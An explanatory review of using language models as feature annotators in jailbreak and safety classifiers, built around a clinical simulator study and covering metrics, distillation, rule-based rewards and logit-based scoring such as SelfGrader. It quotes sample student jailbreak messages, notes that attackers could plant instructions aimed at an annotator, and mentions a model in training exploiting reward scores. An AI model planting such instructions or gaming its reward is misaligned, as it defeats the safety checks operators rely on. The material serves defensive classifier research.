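# Larger language models as feature annotators in safety classifiers

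## What it means to let one model label inputs for another

Companies that offer a chatbot to the public usually also run a safety classifier, a program that reads each message and decides whether the chatbot should answer. Among other things, it looks for jailbreaks, which are messages written to make a language model do what its operator has forbidden. Most safety classifiers go from text to verdict in one step, but some split the work between two models. A language model, the annotator, rates the message on a few named properties. A much smaller model, the downstream classifier, then makes the decision using only these ratings, which are called feature scores.

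*Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak detector for a platform on which medical students interview simulated patients. One message in the data reads "I am a second year medical student. Could I have a case about urology?" Six people rated it on four scales: professionalism and medical relevance, each from 1 to 3, ethical behaviour from 1 to 5, and contextual distraction from 1 to 4, where 4 means no distraction. All six gave it the top score on every scale, so its average scores were (3, 3, 5, 4). The researchers then trained language models to predict the average ratings of messages from the text alone. The trained models score each new message in place of the raters, and a classifier uses the four scores to decide whether the message is a jailbreak attempt.

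Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers in use, shows how four numbers become a decision. It multiplies each score by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and squeezes the sum z into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

Training finds the constant and the weights that best fit a set of labelled examples. Suppose, using invented values, that b is 8 and every weight is −1. The urology request then gives z = 8 − 15 = −7, a jailbreak probability of about 0.1 per cent. A message with the scores (1, 1, 3, 1) gives z = 2, a probability of 88 per cent. If the operator blocks everything above 50 per cent, the urology request passes and the other message is blocked. Many detectors use ensembles of decision trees instead of logistic regression, but these also work from the scores alone.

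After reviewing their detector's errors, Nguyen and colleagues suggested that larger and more capable annotators might read context better, be less easily swayed by distracting insertions, and give more accurate scores. They did not test this. Testing it would mean measuring whether a larger annotator's scores are closer to human ratings and whether misleading text changes them less. The suggestion also raises the question of which errors would remain however large the annotator became.

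### What the split buys and what it gives away

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the opposite arrangement. Each of the two models takes a written policy and a piece of content together, reasons about them in text, and returns a verdict. An operator can change the rule by rewriting the policy, without retraining the model. OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better, and that the time and computation needed for reasoning make the models hard to run on all of a platform's content.

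Such a model also writes out its reasoning, but the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the verdict. In logistic regression on named features, the weights are the decision rule, and anyone can read them. Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) compared the two approaches in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 propose ten yes-or-no features for a task, answer them for every item, and revise the list over fifteen rounds based on the classifier's errors. Logistic regression made the final decision. On a credit-risk task, this method reached 69.0 per cent accuracy, against 50.7 per cent when the same model gave the verdict directly. On sorting online comments by emotion, it reached 41.0 per cent, against 38.7 for the direct verdict. On sorting news by topic, the direct verdict was more accurate, at 89.7 per cent against 81.3.

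The credit result is weaker than it looks. The feature pipeline learned from about 400 labelled examples and the direct verdict from none, and a plain word-frequency classifier trained on the same labels also beat the direct verdict, with 62.3 per cent. Several of the winning features were numerical thresholds, such as a revolving debt burden above 40, which a line of ordinary code could check. The pipeline's lead on emotions is smaller than the spread of the direct verdict's results across the three test splits. The study's narrower findings are still useful. The feature layer needs no more model calls per item than a direct verdict does, and a credit officer can dispute each of its ten lines. But only this layer is readable, and the annotator's reasons for answering yes to a given feature remain as opaque as those behind any other language model output.

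Feature scores also make it faster to revise a system when its policy changes. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) fits a linear model to about twenty feature scores per type of response, and reports that the fitting takes a couple of minutes on an ordinary laptop. Roughly 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate. A team can therefore reweight existing features almost immediately if it has saved the scores. A rule that depends on a new property needs a new feature, and the annotator has to go through the data again. The paper also reports that language models classify more accurately when asked one specific question, such as whether a reply contains an apology, than when they must apply a long policy in a single rating. If that holds generally, it is a reason to split the task even when nobody needs the explanation.

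A team can also replace the annotator and keep the classifier, or the reverse. However, the classifier's weights are fitted to one annotator's scores. If a new annotator gives systematically lower professionalism scores, the classifier's output will be skewed until someone refits it.

Reducing a text to a set of feature scores loses information. Researchers in image recognition built concept bottleneck models, which must describe a picture in human-readable concepts before they classify it, and *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2025) later applied the design to hate speech. Its annotator rates how well each adjective on a list fits a post, and a light classifier decides from the ratings. In the paper's notation, the annotator is a function f from texts to score vectors and the classifier is a function g from score vectors to labels,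 so the system computes g(f(x)). Two texts x and y with the same scores, f(x) = f(y), therefore receive the same decision, however else they differ. Ten yes-or-no features can distinguish at most 1,024 kinds of text, and Butler and colleagues name this bottleneck as a weakness on fine-grained tasks. In the clinical case, a student's instruction to "listen to his forehead" is polite and sounds medical, but none of the four scales captures that it makes no clinical sense. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues found that combining the adjective ratings with a language model's own numerical representation of the text raised performance by 1.8 per cent on average, which suggests that the two carry partly different information, though the difference was small in their data.

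### Counting the errors

Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, can hide the fact that a model's errors are mostly of one kind. When the model judged credit risk directly, its accuracy was at chance level because it called 81 per cent of applicants risky, though only half of the test set was. Detecting this requires counting safe applicants called risky separately from risky applicants called safe.

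Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are jailbreaks, and a detector flags 120 messages, 80 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are jailbreaks, is 80/120, or 67 per cent. Its recall, the share of jailbreaks that it flags, is 80/100, or 80 per cent. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.73, and it falls sharply if either is low. Macro-F1 averages the F1 of each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages wrongly flagged, here 40/900, or 4.4 per cent. Accuracy is 94 per cent, but a detector that flagged nothing would still reach 90 per cent because most of the messages are harmless.

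Unlike these figures, ROC-AUC does not depend on the threshold at which the operator blocks a message. It is the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless message, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because it averages over all thresholds, it can be high for a detector that performs badly at the only threshold an operator can tolerate.

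### Three uses of an annotator

The clinical detector runs its annotators on every live message, as does the hate-speech system, which reached an average macro-F1 of 0.69 on five datasets. Each input therefore adds the annotator's cost and delay. Because the annotator reads the user's message, an attacker can also write text aimed directly at it.

An annotator can instead label a body of training data once. A smaller model, the student, learns from the labels and then handles the live traffic without its teacher. This is called distillation. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026), da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a safety model with 8 billion parameters, to sort roughly 97,000 prompts into seven categories of harm, and trained a range of small models on the result. They tested these on 6,361 items labelled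 by other sources. Separate labels are essential because a student that copied all its teacher's mistakes would get a perfect score on a test the teacher had labelled. On adversarial prompts, the small models matched the teacher within the margin of error. The smallest generative one raised false alarms on 3.8 per cent of harmless prompts, against the teacher's 4.8, a difference of about six prompts on a set that began with 600. The teacher did better on the clean reference items.

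It is often hard to tell how much of a student model's quality comes from its annotator. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of 0.3 billion parameters that averaged an F1 of 87.7 on detecting harmful prompts, within two points of the best competitor, which has 7 billion. GPT-4.1 labelled part of the training data, but only for the type of harm and the jailbreak strategy; the basic safe-or-unsafe labels came from an existing dataset. The training data for *DT-Guard* (2026), another safety model, came from a pool of 1.9 million samples that already had labels. GLM-5.1 wrote out its reasoning, the user's intent, the category of risk and a safety label, in that order, and the developers directly kept the samples on which its safety label matched the original. When labelling is done in advance, delay hardly matters and an attacker can't interact with the annotator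 in real time, though text planted in the training data could still mislead it. However, the student learns the annotator's systematic errors and may be in use for years.

Annotators also supply rewards while another model is in training. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that its replies earn higher reward, and Mu and colleagues built part of that reward from feature scores. For a prompt p and a reply c,

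R_total(p, c) = R_rm(p, c) + Σ wᵢ φᵢ(p, c)

where R_rm is the output of an ordinary reward model trained on human preferences for helpfulness, each φᵢ is a feature score, mostly the annotator's probability that a statement such as "the reply is judgmental" is true, and the wᵢ are the weights fitted on the laptop. The fitting takes pairs of replies of which one is better under the policy, and adds a penalty whenever the better reply does not outscore the worse by at least 1. In human evaluation the resulting chatbot avoided unsafe content in 97.3 per cent of cases and needless refusal in 97.0. A chatbot trained on human safety ratings scored 100 and 84.7.

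Here the model in training is under constant pressure to find replies that score well for whatever reason, even though no outsider is attacking the annotator. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with five different annotators, and the final results varied substantially when only the annotator changed. Size alone does not determine which annotator is best. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the trained model's score on a science benchmark rose from 0.232 to 0.643 when the training scores came from a trained probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. It reached 0.594 with an 8-billion-parameter annotator that wrote its judgments as text. Because the annotators differed in both size and scoring method, the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

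### What "larger" can mean

A larger model is, literally, one with more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Mu and colleagues instead ranked their annotators by the effective compute used to train them. The three smaller sizes used about 0.5, 0.1 and 0.001 per cent as much as the largest. Models with more parameters usually get more training too, but a commercial model's name doesn't indicate either.

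Newer and more expensive models often also reason in text before they answer, and researchers can switch this reasoning on and off in the same model. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two settings for safety classification and for the detection of unsupported answers. Reasoning tended to raise accuracy. But when the threshold allowed at most 1 per cent of safe texts to trigger an alarm, a safety classifier built on Llama-3-8B caught 40.0 per cent of unsafe texts without reasoning and only 13.8 per cent with it. Detection fell because reasoning pushed most probabilities below 0.1 or above 0.9, even for wrong answers, so no threshold could separate confident errors from confident successes. In one case, the probability that a harmless text was unsafe rose from 9 to 99 per cent as the reasoning went on. The experiment tested verdicts, not feature scores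 passed to a downstream classifier. Such a classifier would plausibly lose the same gradations if its input scores were bunched at the extremes.

Safety training also affects how a model labels, and it can work against the benefit of size. Mu and colleagues chose a model trained only to be helpful as their annotator because it labelled disallowed content with higher precision. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) compared three 7-billion-parameter models as annotators of tweets. Zephyr labelled 72.9 per cent of offensive tweets as harmless. On hate speech, Mistral flagged 60.4 per cent of the harmless tweets and Qwen flagged 53.3 per cent. Models of the same size can therefore make opposite errors. Kotte suspects that post-training is the cause but does not claim to have isolated its effect, since the three models also differ in family and data.

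Few studies vary one factor at a time. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compared 14 decision models, which return probabilities in one pass without writing text, with four generative set-ups. Only GPT-5.6 with reasoning and GPT-5.6 without it form a matched pair. Resistance to instructions planted in the text depended on the individual model, not on whether it was a decision model.

The models also differ in architecture. An encoder model processes the whole text at once and turns it into a numerical representation, from which a small final layer computes a score. A generative model, such as a chatbot, works from left to right and produces its answer piece by piece. The clinical detector's annotators came from a set of encoders with 66 to 340 million parameters. Replacing them with a current generative model would change the architecture, size, training compute and safety training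 together, and probably add reasoning as well.

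## Jailbreak detection on a clinical training platform

Nguyen and colleagues built their detector for 2-Sigma, a simulator at the University of Cincinnati's College of Medicine. *A Fuzzy Supervisor Agent Design for Clinical Reasoning Assistance* (Zheng, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes how a student chooses a case, questions the patient, performs a physical examination, orders tests and decides on a treatment, with a separate software agent handling each step. The medical school's *Research Projects* web page adds that students can also speak to the patient, look at diagnostic images and listen to heart sounds. The jailbreak detector reads only text.

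The researchers use "jailbreak" unusually broadly, for messages in which a student becomes unprofessional, irrelevant, unethical or out of context while trying to steer the model toward unsafe, inappropriate or off-task behaviour. A joke in the middle of a medical history can qualify. Because the detector measures the same four properties that define a jailbreak, good ratings were almost certain to predict the verdicts to some extent. The published examples show students joking around, drifting off topic or looking for a shortcut, and none shows a determined attacker. Nobody wrote messages to mislead the annotator either, so the study's error rates are a poor guide to attacks on a public chatbot.

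### From human ratings to predicted ones

*Jailbreak Detection in Clinical Training LLMs Using Feature-Based Predictive Models* (2025) presented the group's first detector, which had no annotator model. People rated each message on the four features, and classifiers learned to recognise jailbreaks from the ratings. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the ratings correlated strongly with jailbreak attempts and the classifiers were highly accurate. Such a detector can't run live because someone would have to rate each message before the simulated patient could answer. The 2026 study reused the human ratings to train its annotator models.

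The four scales have named levels. Professionalism runs from unprofessional through borderline to appropriate, and medical relevance from irrelevant through partially relevant to relevant. Ethical behaviour has five levels: dangerous, unsafe, questionable, mostly safe and safe. Contextual distraction, which concerns whether a message fits the ongoing conversation, has four: highly distracting, moderately distracting, questionable and not distracting.

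Zheng and colleagues also designed a supervising agent for the platform, which uses the same scales to decide how much help a student needs. Its rules are handwritten. For instance, an unprofessional or dangerous message calls for a very high level of assistance. They chose the four features by expert consensus, because these cover the areas where students most often struggle. That is a sensible basis for tutoring, but the features may not cover the ways students misuse the simulator. *LLM-as-a-Fuzzy-Judge* (2025), a related paper on grading students' clinical skills, describes a language model fine-tuned to rate the same features and reports an accuracy above 80 per cent, and above 90 per cent on the major criteria. These figures are the share of the model's assessments that were correct, so they can't be compared with the 2026 study's results, which measure how far a predicted score lies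 from the human average.

Nguyen and colleagues created numeric training targets by replacing each named level with its rank and averaging the six raters' ranks. If four raters call a message appropriate and two call it borderline, its professionalism target is (4 × 3 + 2 × 2) / 6 = 2.67. The average preserves degrees of doubt that a majority vote would discard. But it treats the difference between dangerous and unsafe as equal to the difference between mostly safe and safe. It also gives 2 both when all six raters choose borderline and when three choose each extreme, so some of the raters' disagreement is lost.

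The annotators received either the latest message alone or the conversation up to that point. The longer input was mainly for contextual distraction, since whether a remark is out of place depends on what came before it. In the paper's one printed example, the longer input joins the urology request to the student's next message, "Hi sir, what brings you in today?" It contains no reply from the simulator. If that is typical, the annotators received only the student's side of the conversation, which would make it hard for a model of any size to judge whether a short answer fits.

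The data come from the platform's initial evaluation phase and contain 2,302 messages from 158 conversations. Besides the six feature ratings, each message has a reference label, jailbreak or not, from two people who judged it independently. The paper doesn't report how often the two agreed. The researchers split the data by conversation, using 147 conversations (2,021 messages) for training and validation and 11 conversations (281 messages) for testing. A random split by message would have put parts of the same conversation in both sets, and the detector could have benefited from wording or case details it had seen in training. The stricter split leaves only 11 conversations behind the test results.

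### No advantage for the larger encoders

The study compared seven encoders released between 2018 and 2021. The researchers trained each one separately on each feature, with a small output layer that returns a single score. They measured error as the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared gap between the predicted score and the raters' average. A lower RMSE is better, and large misses raise it disproportionately. The errors were as follows, with the smallest model at the top.

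| Encoder | Parameters (millions) | Professionalism (1–3) | Medical relevance (1–3) | Ethical behaviour (1–5) | Contextual distraction (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 66 | **0.444** | 0.510 | 0.598 | 0.756 |
| BERT | 110 | 0.457 | **0.463** | 0.677 | 0.711 |
| BioBERT | 110 | 0.454 | 0.531 | **0.575** | **0.670** |
| PubMedBERT | 110 | 0.461 | 0.505 | 0.597 | 0.904 |
| RoBERTa | 125 | 0.453 | 0.566 | 0.676 | 0.841 |
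| DeBERTa-v3-Large | 304 | 0.467 | 0.529 | 0.606 | 0.678 |
| BERT-Large | 340 | 0.470 | 0.500 | 0.616 | 0.808 |

The best encoder for each feature explained between 50% and 61% of the variation in the human ratings. R², which is 0 for a predictor that always gives the average rating and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.59 for professionalism, 0.60 for medical relevance, 0.50 for ethical behaviour and 0.61 for contextual distraction. For professionalism, always guessing the average rating would give an RMSE of about 0.70. DistilBERT reduced this to 0.44, which is still almost half the distance between two adjacent levels of the rating scale.

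Larger models were not consistently more accurate. On professionalism, DistilBERT, the smallest model, was the most accurate, and BERT-Large, the largest, was the least. BERT and BERT-Large are the cleanest comparison in the study because they were trained on the same books and encyclopedia articles and differ mainly in size. BERT-Large was less accurate than BERT on three of the four features. Neither BERT-Large nor DeBERTa-v3-Large was the most accurate model on any feature.

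BERT-Large beat BERT only on ethical behaviour, and this is weaker evidence that size helps than it appears, because BERT's scores for that feature were 0.27 points too low on average. Without that constant shift, BERT's error would have been 0.621, almost the same as BERT-Large's 0.615, and a classifier fitted to scores with the same shift would correct for it by learning a lower threshold. The other large model, DeBERTa-v3-Large, scored messages 0.20 points too high on average for contextual distraction. Without that shift, its error would have been 0.647, the lowest of the seven models. Contextual distraction depends more than the other features on following a conversation, so this result is consistent with stronger models reading context better. However, it is only one result, and BERT-Large did poorly on the same feature.

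Models of the same size often differed more than models of different sizes. BioBERT and PubMedBERT both have 110 million parameters and were both trained on biomedical literature, but their errors on contextual distraction were 0.67 and 0.90, a gap more than twice as large as the one between BERT and BERT-Large. Ordinary BERT did better than both biomedical models on medical relevance, where biomedical training would be most expected to help.

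The paper gives one result for each encoder and feature, with no repeated training runs, so some of the gaps between models may be chance, especially on professionalism, where all seven are within 0.03 of each other. The larger encoders also had many more parameters to fit to the same 2,021 messages, and may have had too little data to benefit from them. A large generative model that works from written instructions wouldn't have this problem in the same way. The study's evidence against an effect of size therefore applies to small encoders that learn a rating task from about 2,000 examples.

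### From scores to verdicts

For the second layer, Nguyen and colleagues used the most accurate encoder for each feature and passed the four scores to seven kinds of classifier, all with default settings. These included a single decision tree, which applies a series of thresholds to the scores, and a fuzzy decision tree, whose thresholds are gradual. Three others, random forest, LightGBM and XGBoost, combine many trees. The remaining two were logistic regression and naive Bayes, which treats the four scores as independent pieces of evidence. They also trained the same classifiers on the human ratings, which shows how the detector would perform with an annotator that reproduced the raters' averages exactly.

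The paper reports rates, but the test set of 281 messages is small enough that the rates determine the counts. The test set contained 61 jailbreaks and 220 harmless messages. The table gives each classifier's F1, the number of jailbreaks it missed, and the number of false alarms it raised.

| Classifier | F1 with predicted scores | Missed / false alarms | F1 with human ratings | Missed / false alarms |
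|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.64 | 17 / 32 | 0.86 | 7 / 11 |
| Fuzzy decision tree | 0.77 | 11 / 19 | 0.87 | 7 / 9 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 11 / 17 | 0.85 | 6 / 14 |
| LightGBM | 0.74 | 12 / 22 | 0.84 | 6 / 15 |
| XGBoost | 0.76 | 10 / 22 | 0.84 | 5 / 17 |
| Logistic regression | 0.77 | 9 / 22 | 0.85 | 8 / 10 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.78 | 10 / 19 | 0.86 | 7 / 10 |

With predicted scores, random forest made the fewest errors, 28, and classified about 90 per cent of the messages correctly. A detector that flagged nothing would have classified about 78 per cent correctly. The single decision tree did much worse than the others, with 49 errors. The remaining six classifiers were within six errors of each other, and logistic regression, a simple model, did about as well as the ensembles. Further work on the second layer would therefore probably improve results little, and the room for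 improvement is in the scores, the features and the labels.

Every classifier was more accurate with human ratings than with predicted scores, because predicted scores include the encoders' errors. Apart from the single decision tree, switching to human ratings removed a net 8 to 14 errors per classifier and left 16 to 22. Logistic regression raised 12 fewer false alarms but missed only one fewer jailbreak, while XGBoost halved its misses from 10 to 5. All these counts are small. Even if the messages were independent, the random forest's recall of 82 per cent would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and messages from the same student are not independent.

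The classifiers did much better in cross-validation, where the researchers divided the training messages into five parts and tested each classifier on each part after fitting it on the other four. Average F1 ranged from 0.88 for the single decision tree to 0.91 for naive Bayes, compared with 0.64 to 0.78 on the test set.

Much of this gap arises because jailbreaks were rarer in the test set. They made up 22 per cent of its messages, whereas the cross-validation figures are consistent only if the share was about half. The methods section mentions no rebalancing. When jailbreaks are rarer, the same false alarm rate produces more false alarms per jailbreak caught, which lowers precision. In cross-validation, logistic regression caught 90 per cent of jailbreaks and raised false alarms on roughly 7 per cent of harmless messages. With 22 per cent jailbreaks, those rates would give an F1 of about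 0.83 instead of 0.91. The actual test F1 was 0.77, so performance on new conversations also fell for some other reason. One likely reason is that the encoders had been trained on the same messages used in cross-validation. Unless the researchers retrained the encoders for each of the five rounds, which the paper doesn't describe, the encoders' scores in cross-validation were closer to the human ratings than their scores for new messages can be.

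The paper's ROC-AUC figures don't show how much performance the detector lost on the test set. Again excluding the single tree, they fall from about 0.97 in cross-validation to between 0.85 and 0.88 on the test set. But each test figure equals the plain average of the share of jailbreaks caught and the share of harmless messages passed, which is what the ROC-AUC calculation gives when it starts from yes-or-no verdicts instead of probabilities. The test figures therefore measure performance at one threshold and aren't comparable with the cross-validation figures, which measure ranking across all thresholds.

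### What the detector got wrong

To find weaknesses in the system as a whole, Nguyen and colleagues examined test messages that at least four of the seven classifiers had misclassified. They sorted these by type but did not count the messages in each type.

Some of the missed jailbreaks were jokes attached to a proper question, such as "Tell me about your family history. Any clowns?" The encoders detected too little irrelevance in these messages for the classifiers to flag them. Other missed messages look like ordinary clinical questions, and the researchers doubt the label rather than the detector. For example, it is hard to see why one student's message, "You seem a little disoriented. Does this happen often?", was labeled a jailbreak.

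Some of the missed messages were clinically senseless or unsafe, such as the instruction to listen to a patient's forehead. Students also tried to skip the exercise by politely asking the model for the answer. These requests are professional and medically relevant, but they defeat the purpose of the simulation.

Some false alarms were messages that students had mistyped or sent unfinished. "Jimmy you have any kind" was presumably the start of a reasonable question, but it received low scores. Role-play also set off the detector. One student narrated removing their makeup and entering the room, then greeted the patient as "madame", and the annotators considered this harmless. They also considered casual replies like "You and me both, brother!" and "YEH LET'S GET BUSY SON" harmless. Compared with these judgments, the decision to count the question about clowns as a jailbreak looks arbitrary.

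Messages with both clinical and distracting parts caused false alarms when the distracting part outweighed the clinical one. In one, a student told the patient he had a legal case, recommended a lawyer and then returned to the examination. Short friendly remarks such as "Good for you." fell close to the classifiers' boundary because they have almost no medical content.

### The conjecture about larger annotators

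These errors led Nguyen and colleagues to conjecture that larger annotators would read messages better and score them more accurately. They write that this could reduce several of the errors caused by weak feature signals, and they expect larger annotators to be less susceptible to "injection-style distractions".

In the error analysis, the researchers use "injection" to mean jokes and theatrical asides that students insert into a conversation. Security researchers usually reserve the word for text that gives a model instructions, such as a sentence telling the annotator to award full marks. None of the published messages contains such instructions, so the conjecture as stated is mainly about distraction. The study has no data on whether any of its annotators would resist an instruction.

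A more accurate annotator can correct a classifier's mistake only if the right scores would have led to the right verdict. The paper doesn't include the human ratings of the misjudged messages, so readers have to partly infer from its descriptions which errors a better annotator could fix.

| Type of error | Would a better annotator help? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Joke inside a clinical question | Probably | The irrelevance is plain to a reader, and the encoders underrated it |
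| Unfinished or mistyped message | Probably | A stronger model could often infer the intended question |
| Clinical and casual content mixed | Partly | A better reader could weigh the parts, but must still give one score for the whole |
| Short friendly remark | Partly | Low medical relevance may be the correct score; the preceding conversation could show that the remark fits |
| Role-play that the annotators accepted | Hardly | The message does depart from the clinical tone, and the label excuses it |
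| Casual reply that the annotators accepted | Hardly | The low professionalism score is defensible |
| Ordinary question with a jailbreak label | No | The label itself is doubtful |
| Clinically senseless instruction | No | No feature records medical validity |
| Polite request for the answer | No | No feature records whether the student is doing the exercise |

The results with human ratings give a rough estimate of this division. An annotator that matched the raters' averages perfectly would have cut the errors of logistic regression from 31 to 18 and those of random forest from 28 to 20. More than half of the errors would have remained in both cases. These reductions are not a strict limit, because a capable model might disagree with the raters and be right. For instance, it could rate the forehead instruction as medically irrelevant even if all six people had rated it as relevant, though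 that score would count as less accurate by the study's measure.

Nguyen and colleagues are cautious about how much the system can gain from better annotators, and they expect the quality and consistency of the human labels to remain a constraint. Alongside larger models, they suggest scoring each message in segments, so that an aside about lawyers doesn't lower the score of the clinical question next to it. They also suggest new features for clinical actions, reasoning steps and adherence to the workflow, and a running estimate over the whole dialogue, which might catch students who drift off task gradually.

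The researchers tested none of these proposals, nor did they insert distracting text into messages to see how much the scores would change. Their only evidence on annotator size is the comparison of the seven encoders, which covers a narrow range of sizes and gives the conjecture little support. To test it directly with the same data, researchers could have a larger model score all 2,302 messages, refit the classifiers on the 147 training conversations, and see how far the errors on the other eleven conversations fall toward the counts obtained with human ratings. With 281 test messages, only a large improvement would be distinguishable from chance.

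## How a language model's judgment becomes a number

Researchers who wanted a larger model to score the clinical platform's 2,302 messages would first have to choose how to get scores from it. The encoders that Nguyen and colleagues trained return a number directly. A chatbot returns text, and its judgment can become a professionalism score of, say, 2.4 in several ways. Some of these methods discard much of what the model has computed. If a study uses one method for its small annotator and another for its large one, a difference caused by the method can therefore look like an effect of size.

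### Trained output layers and written numbers

The small final layer that produces an encoder's score is called a regression head. It works on h, the list of several hundred numbers with which the encoder represents a message:

s = w · h + b

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b, and usually the encoder as well, until the scores come close to the human ratings. The score can take any value, so two messages almost never tie, but a score can also fall outside the scale, such as 3.2 when the maximum is 3. The method needs labelled examples for every feature and access to the model's internals. Generative models can also have such a layer. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, added one to Llama-3.2-3B with 100 outputs, one for each safety rule. Each output is the probability that its rule is among the most useful for comparing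 two replies.

Asking a chatbot to write the number down requires no training. The prompt describes the scale, the model writes "2", and a program reads it. Some prompts ask for a justification first. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), a model that checks answers writes a reason of at most 300 characters and then the probability that the answer is correct. Because the reason comes first, it can influence the number.

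The scores a language model writes out tend to be coarse. Li, Gao and colleagues wanted Llama3-70B to score replies on all 100 rules so that they could find the five on which two replies differed most. When they asked for a score between 0 and 1, the model usually returned 0, 0.5 or 1. With so few values, many rules show the same difference between the replies, so the scores can't be used to pick out the top five.

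A longer scale doesn't reliably reduce ties. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had models rate two replies to the same prompt separately and counted how often both got the same number. GPT-4o tied 17 per cent of the pairs on a scale from 1 to 9 and 20 per cent on a scale from 1 to 99. Llama-3.1-8B's tie rate fell, but only from 35 to 24 per cent.

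### Reading the probabilities behind the answer

Language models write in tokens, which are words, parts of words or short numbers. Before writing each token, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Ordinary text generation keeps only the chosen token, which loses most of the information about how close the decision was.

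The simplest way to use the probabilities is to ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether a message is professional, and compare the logits of the two answers:

P(yes) = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

The feature scores that Mu and colleagues used as rewards are mostly probabilities of this kind. They measure how confident the model is that a property is present, which differs from how strongly it is present. For example, a message that is certainly a little rude can get the same P(yes) as one that may be extremely rude.

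Li, Gao and colleagues switched to P(yes) after the written scores proved too coarse, but many of their rules were irrelevant to the conversation being scored. When they applied a rule about animal protection to a conversation about cybercrime, neither yes nor no was a good answer, and the probabilities fluctuated. They therefore added "Irrelevant" as a third answer and used P(yes) − P(no) as the score, which ranges from −1 to 1.

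Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.03 to yes, 0.02 to no and 0.95 to irrelevant. Normalising over yes and no alone gives 0.03/0.05, or 0.60. If yes and no then swap values, a trivial change, the normalised score drops to 0.40, while the difference P(yes) − P(no) only moves from 0.01 to −0.01. However, the difference is also close to 0 when yes and no each have a probability near 0.5. A downstream classifier may need to treat such a doubtful message differently from one to which the feature doesn't apply, and it can do so if it receives the two probabilities separately.

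The resulting reward model scored 95.1 on the safety part of RewardBench, which tests whether a model prefers the better of two replies. The model it was built on scored 92.7. The gain reflects the whole method, including the choice of rules, so it doesn't measure how much the new scores contributed.

When a feature has several levels, the annotator can choose among rating tokens instead. The expected value weights each rating k by its probability:

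s = Σ k · p(k)

Take two messages that an annotator rates for medical relevance from 1 to 3, again with invented probabilities.

| Message | p(1) | p(2) | p(3) | Written rating | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.05 + 1.10 + 1.20 = 2.35 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.40 + 1.10 + 0.15 = 1.65 |

Both messages get a written rating of 2 because 2 is the most likely token, but the model came close to rating A as relevant and B as irrelevant. In a logistic regression with a constant of 8 and weights of −1, where each message's other three scores add up to 6, the written ratings give both messages a jailbreak probability of exactly 50 per cent. The expected values give A a probability of 41 per cent and B 59 per cent, so a threshold of 50 per cent lets A through and blocks B.

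Wang and colleagues compared the expected value with the most likely answer across four models, two benchmarks and several ways of asking. The expected value was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, and the gain was largest for the smaller models. When the models rated each RewardBench reply separately and without written reasoning, accuracy rose from 84.0 to 88.0 per cent for GPT-4o, from 72.2 to 79.3 for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 62.7 to 72.1 for Mistral-7B. The gap between GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B shrank from 11.8 points to 8.7 with no change to either model. Part of the larger model's apparent advantage in written ratings may therefore come from the method discarding information that the smaller model had.

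The expected value can recover less when the model writes out its reasoning before rating. On RewardBench, a brief explanation before the rating cut the standard deviation of GPT-4o's rating probabilities from 0.103 to 0.039, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Once the model has written an argument for one rating, the other ratings become unlikely, even if a different argument would have been almost as natural. The expected value was more accurate without the explanation in 30 of the 40 settings in which models gave scores. These models dated from 2024 or earlier and wrote short explanations, so the result may not hold for models trained to reason at length. The result is consistent with Chegini and colleagues' finding that safety classifiers' probabilities crowd near 0 and 1.

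The expected value, like the average of the human ratings, doesn't show disagreement. A developer can pass the spread of the probabilities to the classifier as an extra feature. Wang and colleagues tried something similar by lowering each score according to its downside risk, and accuracy changed by less than a point.

### SelfGrader's anchored scale

*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a jailbreak detector built almost entirely on an expected value. The annotator receives a user's message in a prompt with instructions to grade its maliciousness, by default from 0 to 100. Every number on the scale must be a single token in the model's vocabulary so that one reading of the logits covers all the possible grades. The detector takes the logits of the number tokens at the first position of the answer, converts them into probabilities, keeps the most likely fifth of the tokens, and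 computes the expected value s⁺.

A model has no fixed idea of what 40 means on such a scale. The prompt therefore contains anchors, which are example messages with their grades, covering different kinds of harm and different degrees of severity. A second prompt, with its own examples, asks how benign the same message is and gives a score s⁻. With equal weights, the final score on the scale from 0 to 100 is

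s = ½ s⁺ + ½ (100 − s⁻)

and the detector blocks everything above 50. A programmer's question about killing a process might get 60 for maliciousness because of the wording but 90 for benignness. The combined score is then 30 + 5 = 35, and the message passes.

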